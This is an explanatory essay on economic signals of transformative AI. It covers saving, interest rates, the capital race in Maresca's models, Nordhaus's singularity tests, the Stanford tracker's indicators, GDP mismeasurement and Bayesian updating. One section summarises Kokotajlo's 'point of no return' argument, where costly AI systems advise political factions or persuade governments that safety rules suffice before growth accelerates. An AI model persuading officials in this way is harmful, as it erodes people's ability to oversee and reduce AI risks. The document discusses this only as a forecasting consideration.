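Elon Musk has predicted that within a decade or two AI will create so much wealth that people won't need to save for retirement. Anyone who believed this and wanted to smooth their consumption would spend more now. Schrager (2026) disputes the prediction in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*.

Fear can raise or lower saving, depending on what people are afraid of. Suppose a worker will earn 100 in the first half of their remaining life and expects to earn 60 in the second. Their γ is 2, they are not impatient, and their savings earn no interest. The table uses invented incomes to show how much of the first 100 they save under different expectations.

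| What the worker expects in the second half | Share of first-half income saved |
|---|---|
| An income of 60 | 20% |
| An income of 120, thanks to AI | −10% (the worker borrows) |
| An income of 60, but a one-in-five chance that everyone dies first | 16% |
| An even chance of 120 or 20 | 31% |
| An income of 60, and savings that double in value | 24% |

The worker who faces an even chance of 120 or 20 expects 70 on average, but saves 50% more than the worker who is sure of 60. An extra dollar is worth so much to someone living on 20 that a worker facing that risk plans mainly for the bad case. This worker saves more than they would without AI if the chance of the bad case is above about 18%, and less if it is below that.

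Higher returns raise saving in the last row because a dollar saved now becomes two dollars later, which makes the worker's future wages worth less today. A person with no later income would instead cut saving from 50% to 41%.

### Saving after machines replace workers

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show that once machines can do all the work, output becomes roughly proportional to the capital stock. Added machines then serve as workers as well as tools, so extra capital doesn't run short of labor. In the simplest version, each dollar of capital produces A dollars a year after wear and tear, and A is also the return on saving.

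The saving rate follows in two steps. The interest-rate formula, without uncertainty, implies that people facing a return of A want their spending to grow by (A − ρ)/γ a year, where ρ is impatience. For spending to keep growing at that pace, the capital stock has to grow at the same pace, so the economy must set aside (A − ρ)/γ of its capital each year. It produces A times its capital, so the share of output it saves is

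saving rate = (A − ρ)/(γA)

The table uses a γ of 2 and impatience of 2%. The last column adds a 3% yearly risk of extinction, which works like extra impatience.

| Return on capital (A) | Growth | Spending as a share of wealth | Saving rate | Saving rate with extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 30% | 0% |
| 30% | 14% | 16% | 47% | 42% |

This is consistent with the rule that people with an EIS below one save less of their wealth when returns rise. They spend 16% of their wealth a year instead of 3.5%, but their income has risen from 5% to 30% of their wealth, so they save a larger share of their income.

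In this economy, a higher return raises the saving rate whenever people are at all impatient. γ affects only how high the rate is, whereas in the share-price formula it affects the direction of the change. With γ at 4, the saving rate rises from 15% to 23%.

Extinction risk lowers saving both before and after AI arrives, but it matters less when returns are high. At a return of 5%, the 3% risk stops saving and growth altogether. At a return of 30%, the yearly risk would have to reach 10% to bring the saving rate back down to 30%.

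A forecaster who expects AI to make people rich should therefore look for low saving before growth accelerates and high saving afterwards. The later rise would give little warning, because growth of 14% a year would already be obvious. The formula also describes an economy that is already growing steadily, and reaching that state might take years.

### The race to own capital

In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Caleb Maresca models households that save because their wealth will determine how much AI labour they control. In his later model, workers save out of fear, which pushes interest rates down.

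In the model, all households start identical and know that transformative AI might arrive in any given year. When it does, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI workers replace all human workers. The total amount of labour stays the same, so the wages that people used to earn now go to whoever owns the AI workers. Each household's share of those workers is proportional to (k/K)^λ, where k is the household's capital when the AI arrives, K is the average, and λ measures how strongly a household's share depends on its wealth.

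A household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more AI labour if λ is 1, 21% more if λ is 2, and 46% more if λ is 4. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share, so households have no reason to race to own capital. That case is equivalent to the model of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish without the risk of extinction.

Under Maresca's parameters, wages come to about 9 cents a year for each dollar of capital in the economy. With λ at 1, each extra dollar of capital a household owns when AI arrives brings it about 9 cents a year of other people's former wages. These payments grow with the economy, but the household also values each dollar less as it gets richer, and with γ at 1 the two effects cancel. At 1% impatience, the stream is worth about 100 times its first payment, or roughly $9. By this rough calculation, a 1% chance that AI arrives next year adds about 9 cents per dollar to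 the ordinary return on capital, which is a strong incentive to own it.

Bonds do not give their owners a share of AI labour, so households will lend only if the interest rate compensates them for this. The table gives the model's first-year interest rates under two forecasts of when AI will arrive. One is from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and the other is from Metaculus, which gave a higher probability to AI arriving in the next few years.

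| Importance of wealth (λ) | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no race) | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

Without a race to own capital, the prospect of growth raises 30-year rates but barely moves one-year rates. The race raises both, and under the Metaculus forecast it lifts one-year rates above 30-year ones. Most of the effect comes from raising λ, which measures how much wealth matters, from 0 to 1, so the result does not depend on extreme values of λ.

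The effect on saving is larger still. Households begin by saving about 80% of output, compared with about 29% in the ordinary steady state with the same parameters. Saving stays high for a long time under Cotra's forecast and falls sooner under the Metaculus one. When λ is 0, households instead consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, using up capital because they expect to be rich. Maresca notes that saving might rise even without a race if γ were below the model's assumed value of 1.

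Because all households save equally hard, each gives up spending but ends up with the same share of AI labour it would have had anyway. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. Maresca concedes that the saving figures are extreme and that obstacles outside the model would moderate them. Maresca also notes that the two forecasts come from people who follow AI closely, and that the average household probably does not share their expectations.

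One critic objected that the saving would not be wasted, because it could help pay for the data centres that transformative AI needs, bringing the technology forward and letting people enjoy its benefits sooner. Maresca accepted that the model leaves out the effect of investment on the arrival date, and said that it would be hard to model realistically. Maresca also replied that both forces probably operate, but that the paper isolates the race to own capital and makes no strong claims about welfare. Maresca added that the extra capital would raise later consumption even if transformative AI never came.

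The criticism weakens the claim that households are trapped more than it weakens the prediction of high saving. A single household's saving has almost no effect on when AI arrives, so its reason to race is the same either way. The prediction has a more serious weakness, which is its assumption that the amount of AI labour is fixed and that households divide it up once. If people could buy newly built AI workers after AI arrives at the cost of making them, as they can buy other machines, owning capital early would be worth much less. Maresca suggests modelling AI labour as expandable through investment, but leaves this to later work.

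### When saving and interest rates move together

Under plain consumption smoothing, interest rates rise while people want to save less. In Maresca's earlier model, households race to own capital and will lend only at a high interest rate, so saving and interest rates rise together. In Maresca's later model, frightened workers want to save more and prefer safe bonds, so the safe rate falls.

Forecasters can learn more from saving and interest rates together than from either alone. Falling saving with rising interest rates fits people who expect to be rich, or who expect everyone to die. Rising saving with falling interest rates fits fear of displacement. A rise in both fits a race to own capital, but it also fits an ordinary investment boom, when companies offer higher returns and some people save more to earn them.

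The saving rate can also stay the same when people want to save more or less. Suppose everybody wants to save less, but companies keep investing the same amount even if interest rates rise. In a closed economy, saving has to equal investment, so interest rates rise until people are willing to save as much as before. The change in beliefs then shows up only in the interest rate.

### Household and national saving

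These models describe the saving of a whole economy, but the figure that newspapers report covers only households. American households saved 4.1% of their disposable income in October 2026, or about $1 trillion at a yearly rate, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). National saving also includes the profits that companies keep and the government's surplus or deficit, so the 4.1% is not comparable with the 80% in Maresca's model or the 30% in the formula.

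AI could move household and national saving in different directions. Suppose AI shifts $100 billion a year from wages to profits, and companies keep all of it to build data centres. If workers keep spending as much as before, household saving falls by $100 billion and the household saving rate drops from 4.1% to about 3.7%, while national saving does not change. If workers cut their spending in proportion to their income, the household rate stays at 4.1% and national saving rises by about $96 billion. The amounts could be large. The five largest AI investors planned to spend about $755 billion in 2026, three quarters as much as all American households saved, and whatever they paid for out of profits counts as company saving.

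Rising share prices also distort the household saving rate, because BEA does not count capital gains as income. Suppose a household earns $100,000 after tax and spends $96,000. If its shares gain $40,000 and it spends $2,000 more as a result, its recorded saving rate falls from 4% to 2%, although its wealth has grown by $42,000. Optimism about AI can therefore lower the saving rate by raising share prices, even among people who have no opinion about AI.

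Ordinary events also move the saving rate a lot from month to month. BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, August 2026* (2026) shows that income rose by $69 billion that month and spending by $191 billion, which implies that the rate fell from about 4.6% in July to 4.1%. The October figures imply that it fell again to about 3.6% in September, then returned to 4.1% as pay, government benefits and investment income rose. TD Bank's *U.S. Consumer Spending Cools in September as Inflation Bites* (2026) says that strong household wealth and a resilient job market supported spending, while real income did not grow and high energy prices reduced purchasing power.

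Low household saving and rising real yields in late 2026 match the prediction of consumption smoothing, but rising prices and a strong stock market explain the low saving without any belief in transformative AI. A response to AI could also be too small to notice. If a tenth of households, with a tenth of all income, raised their saving rate by five percentage points, the national household rate would rise by half a point, which is as much as it ordinarily moves in a month.

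### Whether beliefs about AI change saving

Since the total reveals so little, it makes more sense to ask people who worry about AI what they do with their money. The evidence is thin and mostly about what people intend to do. The most direct comes from *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston brief. It examines the employed respondents in a national survey of about 1,300 household heads, carried out in December 2024 and again in December 2025.

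About 10% of workers in the 2025 survey feared losing their own job to AI. They were about 8 percentage points more likely than other workers to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, after adjusting for income, age and other differences. If fear led to precautionary saving, they should have planned to save more. The share of all workers who expected to save less rose from 11% to 21% between the two surveys.

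Workers who expected AI to make them more productive, and so perhaps better paid, also did not fit the theory. They were less likely than others to expect a lower saving rate. Chapleau and colleagues suggest that people who expect faster pay growth also expect to have more money left over to save.

Money troubles may explain much of the pattern among worried workers. People can save for a future loss only if they have money to spare and the loss is some way off. Of the workers who said they could no longer afford what they had bought the year before, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who could. Controlling for this made the estimated effect of worry about AI slightly smaller and less certain. Workers who had money troubles and also worried about AI were the most likely to expect to save less.

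The survey could also miss a race to own capital. The brief defines the saving rate as the share of income that people plan to save "rather than invest or spend", so a worker who moved money from a bank account into AI shares might report saving less. The survey also records expectations for one year, which may differ from what people later did.

Fear of losing work to AI is common enough that it could affect saving. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Estimates vary widely. Among workers who do not use AI at work, 53% put the chance below 5%, while a tenth of those who use it put the chance above 50%. A large change in saving might therefore come from a small group, many of whom may have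 little to save.

Hartley and colleagues did not measure saving, but they cite earlier research in which workers changed their spending when they feared a layoff. But *Impact of Occupational Unemployment Risk on Household Spending*, an earlier Boston Fed study, used two large American surveys and found that a higher risk of unemployment in a worker's occupation had no significant effect on household spending, even during the Great Recession. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small effect. The two findings are compatible if people react to a threat to their own job but pay little attention to unemployment risk in their occupation as a whole.

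*Does artificial intelligence improve or reduce the level of regional savings?*, a preprint on Chinese cities from 2008 to 2020, reports that saving first rises with AI and then falls (an "inverted U"). This is consistent with the theory, which allows saving to move in either direction, but the data end before ChatGPT, and cities that adopt AI early differ from others in many ways that also affect saving.

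An experiment would separate the effect of beliefs on saving from the effect of money troubles. *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment, in which researchers told randomly chosen workers in the United States and Japan that AI could replace either 14% or 47% of jobs. Both groups revised their beliefs. The researchers then asked about growth, inflation, investment and the workers' own jobs, but did not measure saving. Adding a question about saving would test the theory directly, because the workers told 47% would be no poorer, on average, than the rest.

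## Output and the capital-output ratio: which measures trackers keep or drop

Whatever households do beforehand, a transformed economy should eventually show up in the national accounts, the official record of what a country produces, who earns the income and how much capital it uses. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) turned this idea into six tests that anyone can repeat as new figures come out. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab built its tracker on these tests but kept only three.

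### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as a point after which growth keeps accelerating because better information technology leads to still better information technology. The tests come from a model in which workers and information capital (computers, software and similar assets) produce everything. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, improvements in computers matter less and less. If it is above one, firms shift steadily towards computers, and since the economy also produces computers, each gain in output allows it to make more of them. In one simulation with a fixed number of workers, computers that become 10% more effective each year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth rises beyond the range of the chart after about 70 years.

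The table gives Nordhaus's findings for the United States, from data that ended in the mid-2010s.

| Test | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one? | It is close to one, and the data cannot separate it from one | Unclear |
| Is productivity growth rising? | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
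| Is the capital share rising? | It rose by about half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Is the capital-output ratio rising ever faster? | It had drifted down since 1960 | Negative |
| Is information capital a growing part of all capital? | Yes, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Are official figures missing large productivity gains? | Industries that use computers showed no broad speed-up, as they should have if computers were improving unnoticed | Negative |

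Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and even the two positive tests pointed to a distant date. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital earns 80% of income, and at its recent pace the American capital share would reach 80% around 2100. That date shows how slow the trend was, but it is a poor forecast because it extends in a straight line a process that is supposed to accelerate.

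### Twelve indicators and a simulated baseline

The Stanford lab kept the tests of productivity growth, the capital share and information capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution because nobody produces timely, consistent estimates of it, and the capital-output ratio because its direction is ambiguous. It also dropped the productivity gains that official figures miss because they have no regular series, but it hopes to add them later. The lab then added measures of output, labour productivity, real interest rates, energy use and the role of capital in particular industries.

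To judge whether an indicator is unusually high, the lab fits a trend to its history, typically from 1997 to 2019, and simulates many alternative histories with similar random swings. After 2019 it keeps the simulated trend flat at its 2010 level. If the indicator's latest one-year average is at or above the 80th percentile of the simulated values, the lab calls it mild evidence of transformation, and from the 95th percentile it calls it strong. At or below the 20th percentile, the evidence is contradictory. These were the readings on 1 July 2026:

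| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in total factor productivity and in labour productivity; capital's share of electronics; the highest capital share of any industry; total energy use |
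| Contradictory | None |

Six of the twelve indicators are mild or strong. If the economy were behaving like the simulated histories, chance alone would make two or three of them mild or strong. Six would occur about one time in fifty if the indicators were independent, but several of them measure nearly the same thing.

A flat baseline also makes high readings more likely. Suppose an indicator has risen by 0.3 points a year since 1997 and random swings rarely move it by more than 2 points. By 2026 it is 4.8 points above its 2010 level, and the lab would rate it as strong evidence even if its trend had not changed since AI arrived. The lab chose this baseline deliberately, because it counts the persistence of such trends as evidence. That is defensible if the automation of the past 25 years is the start of the same process. But the lab's notes describe both of its strong readings as continuations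 of historical trends, so those readings are poor evidence that anything new has begun.

The measures for individual industries are harder to explain away. They estimate how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital across its whole supply chain. Suppose a device sells for $100. The assembler's owners receive $40, its workers receive $20, and the remaining $40 pays for parts. Of that $40, the parts maker's owners receive $30 and its workers receive $10. Capital's share is then 70%. If machines could build more machines without human help, the share would be 100%. Capital's share in electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. If AI were close to driving growth by itself, at least one of these two shares would probably be rising.

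### Why the capital-output ratio can go either way

The capital-output ratio is the value of a country's buildings, equipment and software divided by its yearly output. Let s be the share of output that the country saves and invests, g the growth rate and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. In steady growth, investment has to replace the worn-out capital and also enlarge the stock by g, so

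capital-output ratio = s/(g + δ)

With a saving rate of 20%, growth of 2% and depreciation of 5%, the capital-output ratio is 2.86. If growth rises to 30% and the saving rate doubles to 40%, the ratio falls to 1.14. To keep it at 2.86 with growth of 30%, the country would have to save its entire output. Under explosive growth, the ratio must fall below today's level unless capital starts to last much longer.

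At more moderate growth rates, the ratio could rise or fall. With growth of 10%, it would rise above 2.86 only if the saving rate exceeded 43%. Even with no change in saving or growth, the ratio would drop to 2 if a shift from buildings to chips raised average depreciation from 5% to 8%.

The ratio can also rise before it falls, because companies build data centres before those centres add much to output. The table shows a hypothetical economy in which investment rises for three years before growth takes off.

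| Period | Investment | Growth | Ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary years | 20% of output | 2% | 2.86 |
| Three years of building | 25% of output | 2% | 2.99 |
| First five years of explosive growth | 40% of output | 30% | 1.53 |
| Long run | 40% of output | 30% | 1.14 |

In this example, a forecaster who treated a fall in the capital-output ratio as the sign of transformation would be misled for three years, and one who treated a rise as the sign would be right only until growth took off. The fall would come too late to be useful, since 30% growth would already be obvious.

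So far the building phase would barely show in the capital-output ratio. AI-related data centres, hardware and networking equipment accounted for about 0.8% of American output in early 2026, according to *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026). Adding 0.8 points to the investment rate in the formula's ordinary economy raises the ratio from 2.857 to 2.865 in a year.

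Nordhaus expected the capital-output ratio to rise and the Stanford lab expects it to fall eventually, also because they measure capital differently. Nordhaus counts capital by what it can do, so a computer ten times as powerful counts as ten computers. Suppose, as in the earlier example of machines that substitute for workers, that a hundredfold increase in effective machinery raises output about thirtyfold. Effective machinery per unit of output then more than triples. But if only a tenfold increase came from building more machines, and the rest came from better machines at the same cost, the cost of machinery per unit of output falls by two thirds. The same economy would then pass Nordhaus's test while showing the falling ratio that the Stanford lab expects.

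### Counting a rise in real interest rates

In its tracker, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab treats real interest rates more leniently than the capital-output ratio. It counts a rise in real rates as evidence of transformation, although economists dispute the expected direction and several models predict that safe rates would fall. An earlier version, which the lab called the Takeoff Tracker, rated real rates as neutral, and the July version rates them as mild evidence. No other reading changed between the two versions.

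The lab gives two reasons for its choice, and the second is stronger. The first, which economists contest, is that people who expect to be richer save less. The second is that capital becomes more productive. If an economy grows by 30% a year purely by adding machines, the owners pay for the new machines out of what the existing ones earn, so the existing machines must earn at least 30% of their value a year.

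This second argument depends on machines being able to replace workers. Nordhaus recalls that in the 1930s John Maynard Keynes expected the opposite, with capital becoming so plentiful that its return fell almost to nothing. That happens if the elasticity of substitution is below one.

Even where the argument holds, it concerns the return on machines, and the lab measures the yield on inflation-linked government bonds. In some models, fear of AI moves the two in opposite directions. A more direct measure is the capital share divided by the capital-output ratio, which gives the income that each dollar of capital earns before depreciation. With a capital share of 40% and a ratio of 2.86, it is 14%. If the ratio rises to 2.99 during the building phase and the share stays the same, it dips to 13.4%, so it would not give early warning either. With a share near 100% and a ratio of 1.14, it is about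 88%, a rise that would be hard to mistake.

The July reading of real interest rates may also be out of date. Ten-year real yields have risen by almost a percentage point since May, and if they stay this high, the lab's one-year average will keep rising. Under the lab's rules, the increase would count as stronger evidence of transformation even if government borrowing or inflation caused it.

### Whether measured growth has to speed up

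Many forecasters define transformative AI by output growth, but the expected direction of this measure is disputed. The usual argument for explosive growth starts with robots that can produce everything, including more robots. Suppose each robot can build two robots' worth of goods a year, owners put 30% of that into new robots, and 10% of robots wear out each year. The number of robots and total output then both grow by 50% a year. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, considers this a powerful argument and notes that such copying could in principle be very fast, since an octopus can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. But Trammell, who also works on the Stanford tracker, argues that it need not lead to explosive growth in measured output.

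Statisticians calculate real GDP growth as an average of the growth in each good's output, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose robots double the output of every good that exists today, every year. People soon have nearly all they want of these goods and spend only 2% of their money on them. The other 98% goes to newly invented goods, whose output grows by 1% a year. Measured growth is then 2% of 100% plus 98% of 1%, or about 3%. That is roughly the world economy's current rate, even though people in this economy are far better off than we are. Trammell gives the example of old books. Anyone can have unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, so readers spend their money on new books, which are scarce.

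The order in which inventions arrive also affects recorded GDP. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, whose output grows by 5% a year, until somebody invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year. Overall growth slows as people spend more on music. If the quartets later disappear, people have as much food as they would have had without them, but recorded GDP is lower than if nobody had invented them.

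The problem Trammell describes comes from people changing what they buy as they get richer, so it would remain even if statisticians recorded every good perfectly. A more familiar complaint is that GDP leaves out free services such as search engines. Statisticians could in principle fix that by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up each service.

For new goods to keep measured growth low, they must keep arriving, take up most spending, and be harder to scale up than the old ones. This last condition is not obvious, since robots would make the new goods too. Trammell gives two reasons it might hold. Research spread over more goods improves each of them more slowly, and goods that are still expensive sell in small numbers, so their makers have less practice to learn from. Trammell does not claim that slow growth is the most likely result of full automation, and regards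 growth a million or more times faster than today's as a natural central case. But Trammell also sees about one chance in three that something in fixed supply, such as land or the human touch, will hold growth back permanently. Overall, Trammell's median forecast is for growth to peak at about ten times its present rate. For the world economy that is around 30%, which implies about even odds that growth will reach the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

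Growth can also be slower than expected when automation is incomplete. In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, growth accelerates very slowly because production contains "weak links", tasks that still depend on people and that nothing else can replace. If a project has ten equally long steps and machines make nine of them instant, the project takes a tenth of the time, and further improvements to those nine steps can't shorten it. If that tenfold gain arrived over thirty years, it would add about 8% a year to growth, and then the boost would end. *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive* presents a model in which, over some range, better automation lowers wages, people choose to work less, and total output falls. This result requires people to cut their hours sharply, so it is more useful as proof that output can fall than as a forecast.

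### The growth that official figures miss

American investment in computing equipment has reached about $400 billion a year, nearly three times its 2023 level. Most of the equipment is imported, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. According to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), they subtract too much, which also makes measured growth too low.

Suppose Nvidia pays a Taiwanese factory $10,000 to make a chip and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, which sells the finished server to an American data centre for $50,000. Statisticians add the data centre's $50,000 of spending to American GDP and subtract $50,000 of imports. They should also add $30,000 of exports for Nvidia's contribution, but they record no export because the chip was never shipped from the United States and nobody paid separately for its design. The purchase therefore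 adds nothing to American GDP, although Nvidia earned $30,000 from it. Taiwan's statisticians correctly leave the $30,000 out of their figures, so it appears in no country's GDP.

Epoch AI estimates that not counting some of Nvidia's sales as exports lowered measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. That is large compared with the official 1.5% growth figure for the latest quarter, and the gap could approach two points a year by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's profits keep growing at the same pace. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis confirmed that it lacks the data to record such sales as exports. Updated international guidelines call for the change, but it could take years.

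The error depends on how fast the missing income grows, so it would reverse in a slump. If Nvidia's American profits fell by $100 billion in a year, official growth would be about 0.3 percentage points too high. Official figures would therefore understate both the boom and the slump.

Similarly, for an earlier period, Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman Sachs economists had calculated that AI added about $160 billion to American output since 2022, compared with $45 billion in official figures. The difference is about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. Corrections of this size matter for judging whether AI has begun to affect the economy, but they are far too small to hide explosive growth.

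These errors would not always be small in a fast-changing economy. For instance, official agencies are often slow to add new products to their figures, and AI could greatly increase their number. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that forecasters widen the range of growth rates they expect to see, and that anyone confident of explosive growth be a little less confident that the statistics will record it.

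### Decisive events before growth accelerates

Even accurate figures might come too late. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this point and faster growth, but the two may require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time.

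An AI system that cost $10,000 per hour of thought could not replace ordinary workers, so it would add little to GDP. It might still be worth running to advise a political faction, or to persuade a government that its safety rules were good enough. Speeding up the economy requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms, which could take longer than winning a political struggle. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best systems secret and off the market.

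Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, yet world growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Kokotajlo admits that the comparison is limited, because colonial conquest was not a case of people losing control of a technology, and accepts that growth could accelerate years before the point of no return. Kokotajlo's objection is to the timing of GDP growth as a signal, not its expected direction, so ordinary growth is only weak reassurance that no decisive event is close.

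### The capital share

The capital share has the clearest expected direction of any measure in the tracker. In the September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek describe it as a robust result that full automation lowers the share of income going to workers. Once machines can do all the work, almost all income goes to whoever owns them. This direction holds even across models that disagree on other signals, such as wages. In the task model, wages rise and then fall as machines take over more tasks, while workers' share of income falls throughout. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages grow ever faster, but workers' share still shrinks towards zero.

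Before full automation, the capital share could stay flat or even fall, because adding machines that complement workers raises the workers' share. Cheaper machines can have a similar effect. Suppose machines do half of all tasks at the same cost as people, so that capital earns half of income, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If machines then become four times cheaper, a smaller share of spending goes to the automated tasks, and capital's share of income falls to a third. Machines would have to take over two thirds of all tasks to bring it back to a half. An economy could therefore automate many more tasks with no visible change in the capital share.

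Measured capital income can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The simplest measure counts everything that employees do not earn, including rents, mineral royalties, the income of the self-employed, and the money firms set aside to replace worn-out equipment. Higher house rents or oil prices therefore raise it without any automation. Nordhaus notes that some analysts attribute much of the increase before 2015 to housing or measurement errors. The increase also began long before today's AI.

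The AI boom itself can raise the share in ways that involve no replacement of workers:

- A trillion dollars of AI equipment that wears out at 25% a year needs $250 billion of income a year just to replace it, or about 0.8% of American output. The same sum invested in assets that wear out at 5% a year needs only $50 billion.
- Nvidia earned about $120 billion in the United States before tax in the year to January 2026. The income figures include this money even though GDP misses most of it, and with a capital share of about 40% it raises the share by roughly a quarter of a percentage point. The profits show that Nvidia can charge high prices for its chips, and they would fall if competitors caught up.

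Both effects are modest, but together they could match a year or two of the trend Nordhaus found after 2000. Forecasters can remove some of the distortion by subtracting depreciation and by looking only at nonfarm businesses, where housing matters much less. They can also check whether capital's share is rising in industries that use AI as well as those that sell it.

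## Comparing the signals and forecasting with those of uncertain direction

The capital share is one of the few signals for which most models predict the same direction. The table compares it with the other signals, showing the direction economists most often predict for each as transformative AI approaches, what would reverse that direction, and how long the signal takes to react.

| Signal | Direction most often predicted | What reverses it | Time to react |
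|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term real interest rates | Up | Buyers of safe bonds fear losing income, or AI makes government debt safer | Days |
| Share prices, whole market | Up, in most finance models | An EIS below one, or fear of extinction | Days |
| AI companies' capital spending | Up | Firms already own the capacity they want | Months |
| Chip rents | Up | Supply outgrows demand, or software improves while ε is below one | Days to months |
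| Data-centre electricity use | Up | ε below one, or a leap in software on existing computers | Two to three years |
| Average wages | Up at first | Automation outpaces the building of machines | A year or more |
| Saving rate | Down before AI arrives | Fear of displacement, or a race to own capital | Months, with a lot of noise |
| Capital-output ratio | Down in the end | Companies build well before output grows | Years |
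| Capital share | Up | New machines complement workers | Years |
| Measured output growth | Up | Spending moves to new goods that are hard to scale up | Too late to warn anyone |

The fastest signals are also the most disputed. Bond and share prices react within days because they depend on beliefs, but their direction therefore depends on who holds those beliefs and how those people would act on them. The capital share has a clearer direction because it reflects work that machines have already taken over. A forecaster who used only signals with a settled direction would lose most of the early warning.

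Even a daily price can reflect news late. Christensen and Rudebusch discuss Hillenbrand's earlier finding that the three days around each Federal Reserve meeting accounted for essentially all of the long fall in American interest rates before the pandemic. Hillenbrand argues that investors use the meetings to take stock of slow trends, including ones the Fed does not control. If so, news about AI might affect bond prices at the next Fed meeting rather than when a company releases a model. But the meetings have accounted for none of the rise in rates since 2020, so the decades-long pattern ended when rates stopped falling.

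### Four causes of ambiguity

For share prices, the direction depends on people's preferences, particularly the EIS. Preferences probably change slowly, so past responses to ordinary growth news should help settle the question. Cieslak and Pang (2020), in *Common Shocks in Stocks and Bonds*, found that between 1983 and 2017 American share prices and bond yields both tended to rise in months when professional forecasters raised their growth forecasts. An EIS above one would produce this pattern, but so would a central bank that raised interest rates only a little in response to faster growth. The evidence also comes from ordinary changes in growth, which may affect distant dividends and discount rates very differently from a permanent jump.

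Whether expectations of transformative AI raise or lower the yields on safe bonds depends on who holds the bonds. Workers who fear displacement push yields down, while shareholders who expect to be rich push them up. The mix of bondholders can change faster than preferences do, and AI could change it by moving wealth from one group to the other. A relationship between growth and interest rates estimated from the 1990s might therefore fail during an AI boom even if nobody's attitude to risk or saving had changed.

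The expected direction of both chip rents and electricity use depends on the price elasticity of demand for AI, which is uncertain. The elasticity is the easiest cause of ambiguity to investigate, because companies sell AI output every day at prices that researchers can record. But the best estimates are close to one, the value at which the expected direction changes.

For wages, saving and the capital-output ratio, the expected direction depends on the stage of the transition. A forecaster may know the whole predicted path and still not know where on it the economy is. Investors face a milder version of this problem with US employment figures. Cieslak and Pang found that investors treat the figures as news about growth during recessions, but mainly as news about interest rates during expansions. In expansions, share prices often rise on bad employment news because investors expect lower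 rates. Investors can cope because they usually know whether the economy is in a recession, but forecasters have no comparable marker for the stages of an AI transition.

The reason a signal's direction is uncertain affects how much a forecaster can learn from experience. An elasticity that stays above one for several years will probably be above one next year. But ten years of rising wages would lead a forecaster to expect further increases, and in some of the wage models wages collapse right after such a rise.

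### Updating when the models disagree

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, and then long-term yields fall. If the technology is not coming, the chance of a fall is 0.5. If it is coming, the answer depends on the model. Under model A, people who expect to be rich save less, so yields usually rise and the chance of a fall is only 0.2. Under model B, good news about AI makes safe bonds more attractive, and the chance is 0.8. (All the probabilities in these examples are invented.)

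The forecaster first averages the two chances, using the weight given to each model, and then divides by 0.5 to get the likelihood ratio.

| Weight on model A | Weight on model B | Chance of a fall if AI is coming | Likelihood ratio | The 30% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.40 | 14.6% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.64 | 21.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 30.0% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.68 | 1.36 | 36.8% |
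| 0% | 100% | 0.80 | 1.60 | 40.7% |

With equal starting weights on the two models, the fall does not change the forecast, but it shifts weight toward model B. If transformative AI is coming, B is now four times as likely as A to be right, because the fall was four times as probable under B. If the technology is not coming, the fall is not evidence for either model. Averaged over both possibilities, the weight on B rises from 50% to 59%.

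Averaging the two models' answers, 14.6% and 40.7%, gives 27.7%, which is too low because the model that predicted the fall better should get more weight. Weights of 41% on the first answer and 59% on the second give 30%. The error is small here, but it would grow if the models' predictions differed more.

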